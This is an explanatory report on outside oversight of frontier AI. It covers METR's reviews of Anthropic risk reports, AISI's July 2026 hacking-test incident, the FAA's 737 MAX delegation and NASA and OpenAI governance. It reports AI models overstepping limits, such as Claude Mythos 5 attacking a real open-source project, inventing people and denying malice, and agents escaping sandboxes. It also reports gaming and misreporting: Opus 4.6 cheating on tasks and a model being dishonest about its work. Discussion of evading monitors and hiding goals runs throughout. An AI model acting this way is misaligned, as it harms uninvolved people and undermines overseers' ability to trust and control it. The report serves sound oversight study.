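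Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked into it again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's reviewers caught the error without seeing any training code because they knew which fact mattered and asked about it twice.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account matched Anthropic's, which is slight evidence that the answers were accurate. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next.

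METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It mainly disputed the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might hide bad goals without any complex reasoning, because training had taught it not to mention them. The model might also recognise a test without complex reasoning, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

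An earlier version of the review contained 23 objections, six of them significant. The published version contained 12, three of them significant, mostly because Anthropic had improved its report.

METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the models' reasoning, and was pleased that the company suggested steps toward this. But METR's question had led to a correction in the report, not a fix to the training process, and the technical error that let graders read the reasoning went on to affect Opus 4.6.

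### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic (2026) published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after the model's public release. It had concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more subjective than it would like. It wrote the report to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

METR's official review began the next day. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. Anthropic had not examined in depth how often the model detected that it was being tested, or how that changed its behaviour.

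METR's own tests added to the doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is also much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but if Anthropic's assessment had missed some bad behaviour, it could have missed more serious behaviour too.

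Anthropic privately told METR about methodological faults in its test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected faults. That seems the right reaction, because an error is evidence about how carefully a company checks its work even when correcting it makes the model look less dangerous.

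Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR recommended that the company monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code instead of 10%. It also recommended using several different AI models for important checks, such as scanning training tasks for bad incentives, and having people verify the results, so that one model's blind spot would matter less.

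The review did not find the grading error in Opus 4.6's training, which Anthropic disclosed in April. METR had used a list of assumptions in the pilot but does not describe using one in this review. If METR had asked directly about grading, Anthropic might have checked, but it could also have given a wrong answer in good faith, as it had the year before.

### The survey of 16 employees

The third review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. The danger is that AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

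Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It added that AI research is likely to be among the first fields that AI automates, so the model could not automate other dangerous fields either. Anthropic therefore concluded that the risk was very low.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the automated tests that Anthropic used for this purpose, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. These were the answers:

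| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answer | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five people who had given a worrying answer never directly took it back. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but then the person's answer is missing and can't be counted as a no. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It affected only one of the 16 participants, but that was one in five of those whose answers suggested danger.

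METR had missed this as well. Reviewers who work from a company's summary tend to repeat the summary's mistakes. In its March review, METR discussed the same survey and wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-ups.

Another weakness was that Anthropic sent follow-up direct messages only to the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it too had read only summaries. Even without pressure, the follow-ups could only make the model look safer. If one in five employees misread the question, about two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" would have misread it too, but nobody asked them to reconsider.

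The lowest answer available, "under 50%", was also far too high to show that the chance was very low. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

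The survey's wording could also have influenced employees' answers. In the title and opening line, Anthropic told them it would use the answers to decide whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor issue and recommended neutral wording and a larger sample.

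METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, citing its earlier experiment in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and the true risk would be lower than their ratings implied. But METR was especially sceptical that people can guess how much more a new model could do with better tools, and those guesses could be too high or too low.

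METR found gaps in the rest of the argument too. It thought AI research would probably be automated early, but Anthropic had asserted this without arguing for it. AI could also speed up research enormously without fully replacing researchers. Suppose people spend 10% of their time choosing what to study and 90% carrying it out. If AI did that 90% almost instantly, research could go about ten times as fast while people still made all the choices about what to study.

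### Why a correct conclusion was not enough

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, would likely have disagreed with the conclusion, and might have graded some of its objections as critical.

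An argument that reached the right answer is still worth criticising, because the company will use the same kind of argument again for a model where the answer could be different.

Suppose a survey like this gives a reassuring result 90% of the time when a model can't automate research and 60% of the time when it can. If the chance that the model can is 2% before the survey, a reassuring result lowers it to 1.3%. The conclusion that automation is very unlikely is right, but it was already right before the survey. For a later model with a 20% chance, the same result lowers it only to 14%. A company that trusted the survey because its conclusion was right last time could easily approve a model it should have stopped.

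Anthropic had partly anticipated this, expecting such assessments to become much more ambiguous. By August it was reporting signs that its models' ability to do research and development by themselves was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR therefore found the weakness while it was still fairly harmless.

METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic would make the expected corrections. Those corrections were to acknowledge the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. They would make the report more accurate but would not fix the survey's weaknesses.

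### What METR could not do

All three reviews came after the models were in use. METR began work on the automated research section on 6 March and gave Anthropic its final text 52 days later. By then Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos Preview, and the review did not apply to it.

Reviewing a model before release would be feasible but harder. The Opus 4.6 sabotage review took about three weeks, which would be a serious but not unreasonable delay. But METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. Without that evidence, METR would have had to demand better tests or accept more doubt, and would probably have objected to some models that turned out to be fine.

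METR also had no power to block a release. Under the agreement for both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It did not use the veto, and its only edit was to have METR rephrase one minor point that revealed too much about training. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared, which gave Anthropic a reason not to use the veto. Even so, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a sentence to avoid it.

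METR saw only what Anthropic chose to share and had to trust many of its answers, so a company that wanted to mislead METR probably could have. The errors METR found look more like carelessness than deceit, and Anthropic itself supplied the details that revealed them.

### Who could have ordered a review in August

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

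The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board, gained the power to order an outside review and approve the reviewers on 29 April, according to Anthropic's update log. But thezvi, who worked through the August report, notes that the Trust had not requested a review and recommends that it do so next time. There is no published evidence that Anthropic arranged one itself.

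Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can each declare that too much is missing. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

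The July version also clarified the threshold in a way that makes it harder to cross. The threshold is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a coherent reason, but the change also means that outsiders must see the report in fewer cases.

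When a formal review happens, the policy gives the reviewer more freedom than METR had. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct. They are supposed to receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and to comment within 30 days. Their findings are advisory, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if its case depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

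An outside reviewer in August could have examined, among other things, Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice if its models were behaving dangerously. In response to that argument, thezvi pointed to the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which the company had found only by searching old transcripts. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised at least one concern that thezvi shared. But Claude is the system under examination, so its review can't replace an independent one.

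### The Frontier Risk Report

METR also tried an arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR, not the companies, wrote the argument. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR published in May, addresses whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

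Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies could not approve or veto the public report, which made METR more independent than it was in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR also chose the question, so no company could keep the scope narrow as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

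But each company could still remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that it did not note the removal of several interesting supporting details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relations with them.

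Any company could also have left without the public being told, at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

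## When the overseer errs: the UK AI Security Institute and the US aviation regulator

METR could see only what the companies chose to show it. Government bodies often have more authority or better access, but they also make mistakes, and few people can catch those mistakes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave AI agents open internet access, and one agent used that access against people uninvolved in the test. Several years earlier the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved an airliner without fully understanding part of its flight-control software, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people.

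### A hacking test with the safeguards off

AISI measures AI agents' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An agent gets a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 such attempts. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find out the most the models could do.

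In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs and 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

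AISI does not name any person or committee that approved the set-up in its public account. It describes both internet access and disabled filters as common practice. The developers must have accepted the use of disabled filters in general, because they let AISI, as a trusted partner, turn theirs off. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It seems that nobody had to approve the risk again for Mythos 5, although it was a stronger model.

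AISI already used finer-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, so the tests in which a misbehaving agent could probably do the most damage had the loosest controls.

AISI's own experts had reason to doubt the old judgement. On 21 July, AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Two days later it published a post on how it stress-tests AI companies' monitoring software. On 25 July, in a test that had no monitoring software, the agents began acting against outsiders. The finding did not predict this, because cheating is much milder than deceiving strangers, but it did show that models were breaking the rules in this kind of test. The people who knew this worked for the same organisation as those who ran the test.

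### Who noticed, and when

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within minutes the evaluation team began reviewing what the agent had been doing and soon found the malicious code. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

The response was quick, but the alert came only after the misconduct had gone on for up to three days. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) puts the attempt on the software project alone at 34 hours. No person or program was watching the test for this sort of behaviour. General monitoring caught it because the traffic looked suspicious. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have found out much later, as Anthropic did with its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

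Meanwhile, outsiders were reviewing the agent's work. A member of the public became suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and carried on, which suggests that this person noticed the problem before AISI did. The maintainer then refused the code. Both people acted as expert reviewers should, without knowing that they were the last safeguard in a British government test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

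Someone who read 20 of the 122 transcripts in full, chosen at random, would have had about an 85% chance of coming across at least one of the 10 runs with misconduct. But reading transcripts after the runs finish cannot protect anybody while they are under way.

A colleague reviewing the test beforehand might have caught other faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. The instructions also did not forbid the agent from deceiving people or using the internet against them, because AISI had not thought it clear that models trained to behave well needed such rules. Neither fault fully explains the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

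### Whether clearer instructions would have helped

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) introduced a closer study of the model's conduct on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would be harmful.

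After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Asking a model whether it understands the limits of a test is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do. Written limits help, since 12% is far better than 100%, but no overseer should rely on them alone. They might work better in the original instructions, where a tester would normally put them, than in a summary of earlier work.

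Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though usually a smaller one. Anthropic made its own assessment and exchanged findings with AISI. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those replays started partway through the run that went wrong, so the figure does not mean Mythos 5 would attack in 83% of new tests. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 took some kind of unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs.

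Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid justifications that AISI counted favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. A tired reviewer reading the transcripts could accept that conclusion, particularly in a test where most things really are simulated. To check it, the reviewer needs to look up who runs the project rather than judge whether the reasoning sounds plausible.

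Monitoring software can make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident at Anthropic, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed the conduct because the model's reasoning made it seem justified. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both claims could be true, since the incidents and monitors may have differed.

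### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and could now resume most of its work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

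Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of having it by default. This deals with the outdated approval better than monitoring does, because someone has to reconsider the risk when a stronger model arrives. It will also cause some false rejections, since a few agents may be denied a tool they need from the internet and so look less capable than they are.

AISI agreed to give METR the transcripts for an independent review. This is a sensible step, since nobody above AISI checks its tests, but reviewers can learn much more from transcripts about the agent's conduct than about why staff left an old risk judgement in place.

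The US government now treats testing as a source of danger. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and verifying containment before restarting. AISI lacked purpose-built monitoring in July, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after the outage its agents had caused.

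### How Boeing came to review its own aircraft

AISI made its mistake while doing the testing itself, whereas the FAA made its mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX after handing much of the expert review to the manufacturer.

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to operate. The FAA is responsible for both but has long authorised people outside the agency to do part of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a company can run a unit whose members act for the FAA. Boeing employs the members of its unit. The FAA used to appoint such representatives individually, but under ODA Boeing picked them and they reported to Boeing managers.

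The 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development:

| | First design | Design that entered service |
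|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High-speed manoeuvres | Low speeds as well |
| Largest movement of the stabiliser each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What set it off | Steep angle together with high g-force | Steep angle alone, as measured by one sensor |

The second design allowed a broken angle sensor to set off MCAS by itself, which could not normally happen in the first, and allowed MCAS to activate again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

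### What the FAA's specialists did not know

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA had known about MCAS but had not understood how much it had changed. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about it, so nobody could easily see the combined effect of the changes. The panel believed that technical staff who knew the details would probably have demanded a special examination, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way.

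Boeing had some of the missing information. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

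Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing that the system activated only in rare high-speed conditions.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots, who did not know the system existed, lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

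The FAA could have prevented the second crash. After the first, it reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials presumably expected the fix to arrive in time, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

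Before the crashes, the FAA's experts lacked the material they needed to recognise the fault. After the first crash, they recognised and quantified it, but the people in charge did not ground the plane. More experts might have helped with the first failure but probably not with the second.

The design formally had two reviewers, the Boeing unit and the FAA. But the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS, including its errors, so its approval added very little protection.

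### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each member of units like Boeing's, and it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Such a rule would have forced the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. The law also punishes managers who interfere with unit members.

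The expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and the order of temporary layoffs. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

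The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's authority. It took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX planes in 2019 and for the 787, another Boeing airliner, in 2022. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on an aviation blog, says that FAA officials tried to return this work to Boeing in August 2023. According to the post, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems with the 737 were increasing and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The plan was stopped in January 2024 because a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

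The next attempt, which began in September 2025, went much better. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, and FAA (2026) announced on 17 July that their findings had been comparable over eight months. It also announced that Boeing would again issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. The agency will continue its inspections and audits. It had renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

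Alternating weeks is a reasonable way to test a delegated reviewer, since both sets of inspectors saw planes from the same production lines. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults. However, they knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they may be less careful once the comparison ends. The comparison also would not have revealed faults that neither side knew how to look for.

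The experiment also provides little evidence about the kind of review that failed with MCAS. Those inspectors check whether a plane matches its approved design, and every MAX that crashed could have passed that check. Boeing's new authority does not let it approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions of the plane.

### What a regulator has to keep

Defenders of delegation usually argue that a company's engineers know the product best and that a regulator could never hire enough people to review everything. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, fewer than 100 of whom have historically worked directly on Boeing, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. That ratio of 100 to one overstates the problem, because most of Boeing's engineers design planes rather than review them. But at the time of the MAX reviews, the FAA office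 that supervised Boeing's unit had only about 45 people, and the unit had about 1,500.

The defence of delegation is largely right. Regulators have relied on delegation for decades, and flying became very safe during that time. If the FAA reviewed every bracket and cable itself, it would delay safe planes and leave its few specialists less time for unusual features. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend abolishing delegation.

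But the FAA might have caught the fault in MCAS with a few flight-control and human-factors specialists, not 45,000 engineers, if those specialists had seen one complete description of the final design and the result of the 2012 simulator session. It is therefore most important that a regulator decides for itself which parts to delegate, and has a duty to reconsider whenever the company changes the design. At Meta, the product team had a large say in whether its own project was unusual enough to need expert review. A manufacturer has a similar advantage if it decides which of its changes are worth mentioning.

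To make that decision well, the regulator needs specialists who still review some designs themselves, because those who only audit paperwork may gradually lose the ability to spot design flaws. The specialists also need the raw test results and a way to speak to the company's engineers without a manager present, which is easier if the engineers' pay and promotion don't depend on that manager. NASA goes further by giving its technical experts a separate line of authority.

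The regulator must also be willing to use its power. The House committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing over their own specialists, for example on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. An agency with all the experts it needs can still get little from them if its managers treat the manufacturer as the customer.

### Staffing at government AI testing bodies

Recent counts of technical staff are scarce, but AISI had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as larger and better funded than its US counterpart, with £360 million in government money, while the US body would receive about $10 million this year. The amounts are not directly comparable because the British figure appears to cover more than one year. Still, at $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for only 40 specialists,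 with nothing left for computers.

The US body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets some of its tests from partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with Scale AI, which has tested about 30 models on them. Experts chose the questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Using a partner's work is sensible for a small agency, but the agency would still need its own chemists to tell whether the questions covered the right dangers.

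The European Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it employed more than 125 people. That number includes lawyers, economists and policy staff, so it is a poor estimate of how many could examine an AI model.

These bodies have fewer people and less authority than the FAA did, and in Britain the difference in authority matters more. An aviation regulator can ground an airliner, making it illegal for airlines to fly passengers in it. AISI has no such power over a model and tests models under voluntary agreements. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published, says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI said in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to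 Mythos 5.1. The article also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI did eventually get Mythos 5.1, since Järviniemi and colleagues included it in their experiments.

AI oversight in Britain is weaker than delegation. The FAA gave Boeing part of its authority and could take it back, as it did in 2019. AISI never had such authority to delegate, and AI developers already do most of the reviewing of their own models.

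Aviation also has agreed standards for what a safe plane must do and a long record of crashes to learn from. The FAA could compare its inspectors with Boeing's because both were checking planes against an approved design. Nobody has an equivalent design for how a language model should work internally, so two teams of testers could disagree about a model even if neither had made a mistake.

Late changes pose almost the same problem for AI overseers as they did for the FAA. Boeing made MCAS stronger after the FAA's specialists had formed their view of it, and AI developers update their models far more often than Boeing updates its planes. An overseer that examined a model in March may know very little about the version people are using in June, even if both have the same name.

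The EU's position is closest to the FAA's. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, fine their providers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which would ease the shortage of staff. It would still need someone who knows enough to choose those experts well and recognise a weak evaluation.

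## Organisational designs that keep expert challenge independent

An organisation can hire excellent experts and still leave them dependent on the people they are supposed to challenge. Most remedies change whom the experts answer to or what they have the power to stop. NASA tried one of the most thorough remedies after it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

### Separate technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

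The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its budget and schedule, and could also waive its technical requirements. The board recommended transferring this power to an independent technical authority. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because foam had hit earlier shuttles so often that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

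NASA did much of this. In 2005 it gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists in particular systems. Under a new administrator, NASA soon moved most of it to the engineering departments of its field centres. That put the authority closer to the work, but probably also closer to people whose jobs depend on the projects. NASA still has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, whose funding the projects do not control. If a specialist and a project manager can't agree, the dispute goes up both their chains of command, and the administrator settles it if nobody lower down can.

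An important test came in June 2006, when chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery. They worried that foam might come off a part of the tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither Scolese nor O'Connor appealed. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, because risky launches usually end well. Still, he knew what his experts thought and had to defend his decision in public, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries never reached the top managers as a formal objection.

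We can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether the new arrangement worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. Even if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68%. NASA also made many other changes, such as inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

AI developers could adopt the rule on waivers fairly easily. A company that bars graders from reading a model's chain of thought, or test agents from reaching the internet, could name a specialist outside the product teams who must approve any exception and any restart after a breach. At OpenAI, the hacking tests could not have resumed on 7 July 2026 without that specialist's approval. But the approval would have been of little use if nobody had told the specialist about the agents' message board.

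### Power to block at OpenAI

OpenAI gives the strongest power to block a release to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of part-time directors on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can overrule management, but the specialists closest to the work can only advise. An internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions.

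The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its record in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

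The committee's delays are better evidence than a power that has never been used. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because managers have a good reason to answer a question from someone who could stop the launch. But OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught faults the staff had missed or waited for tests that were running late. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays caused little disruption.

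The restructuring agreements require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. But in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The campaigners found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. They do not know whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes before agents broke into Hugging Face. A few part-time directors can block only what they know about, and they learn about most things from the company. A small staff with direct access to test results and incident records would help more than a stronger veto.

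### Release reviews and safety cases

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has put more checks in front of the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review before employees use a model is valuable because the incident involved an unreleased model.

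OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a team that wants to let employees use a new model might argue that the model cannot reach the internet unnoticed, and support this with the results of attempts to escape the sandbox and tests of the monitoring software. A reviewer can then attack the weakest part of the argument. The burden of proof falls on the people who want to go ahead, as the Columbia board thought it should.

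In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that lets OpenAI choose which ones the group sees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, usefully requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to write down why and under what foreseeable conditions the reasons might stop holding. AISI had no similar requirement to prompt it to reconsider its old judgement about internet access.

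The new system has stopped at least one release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, explained that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

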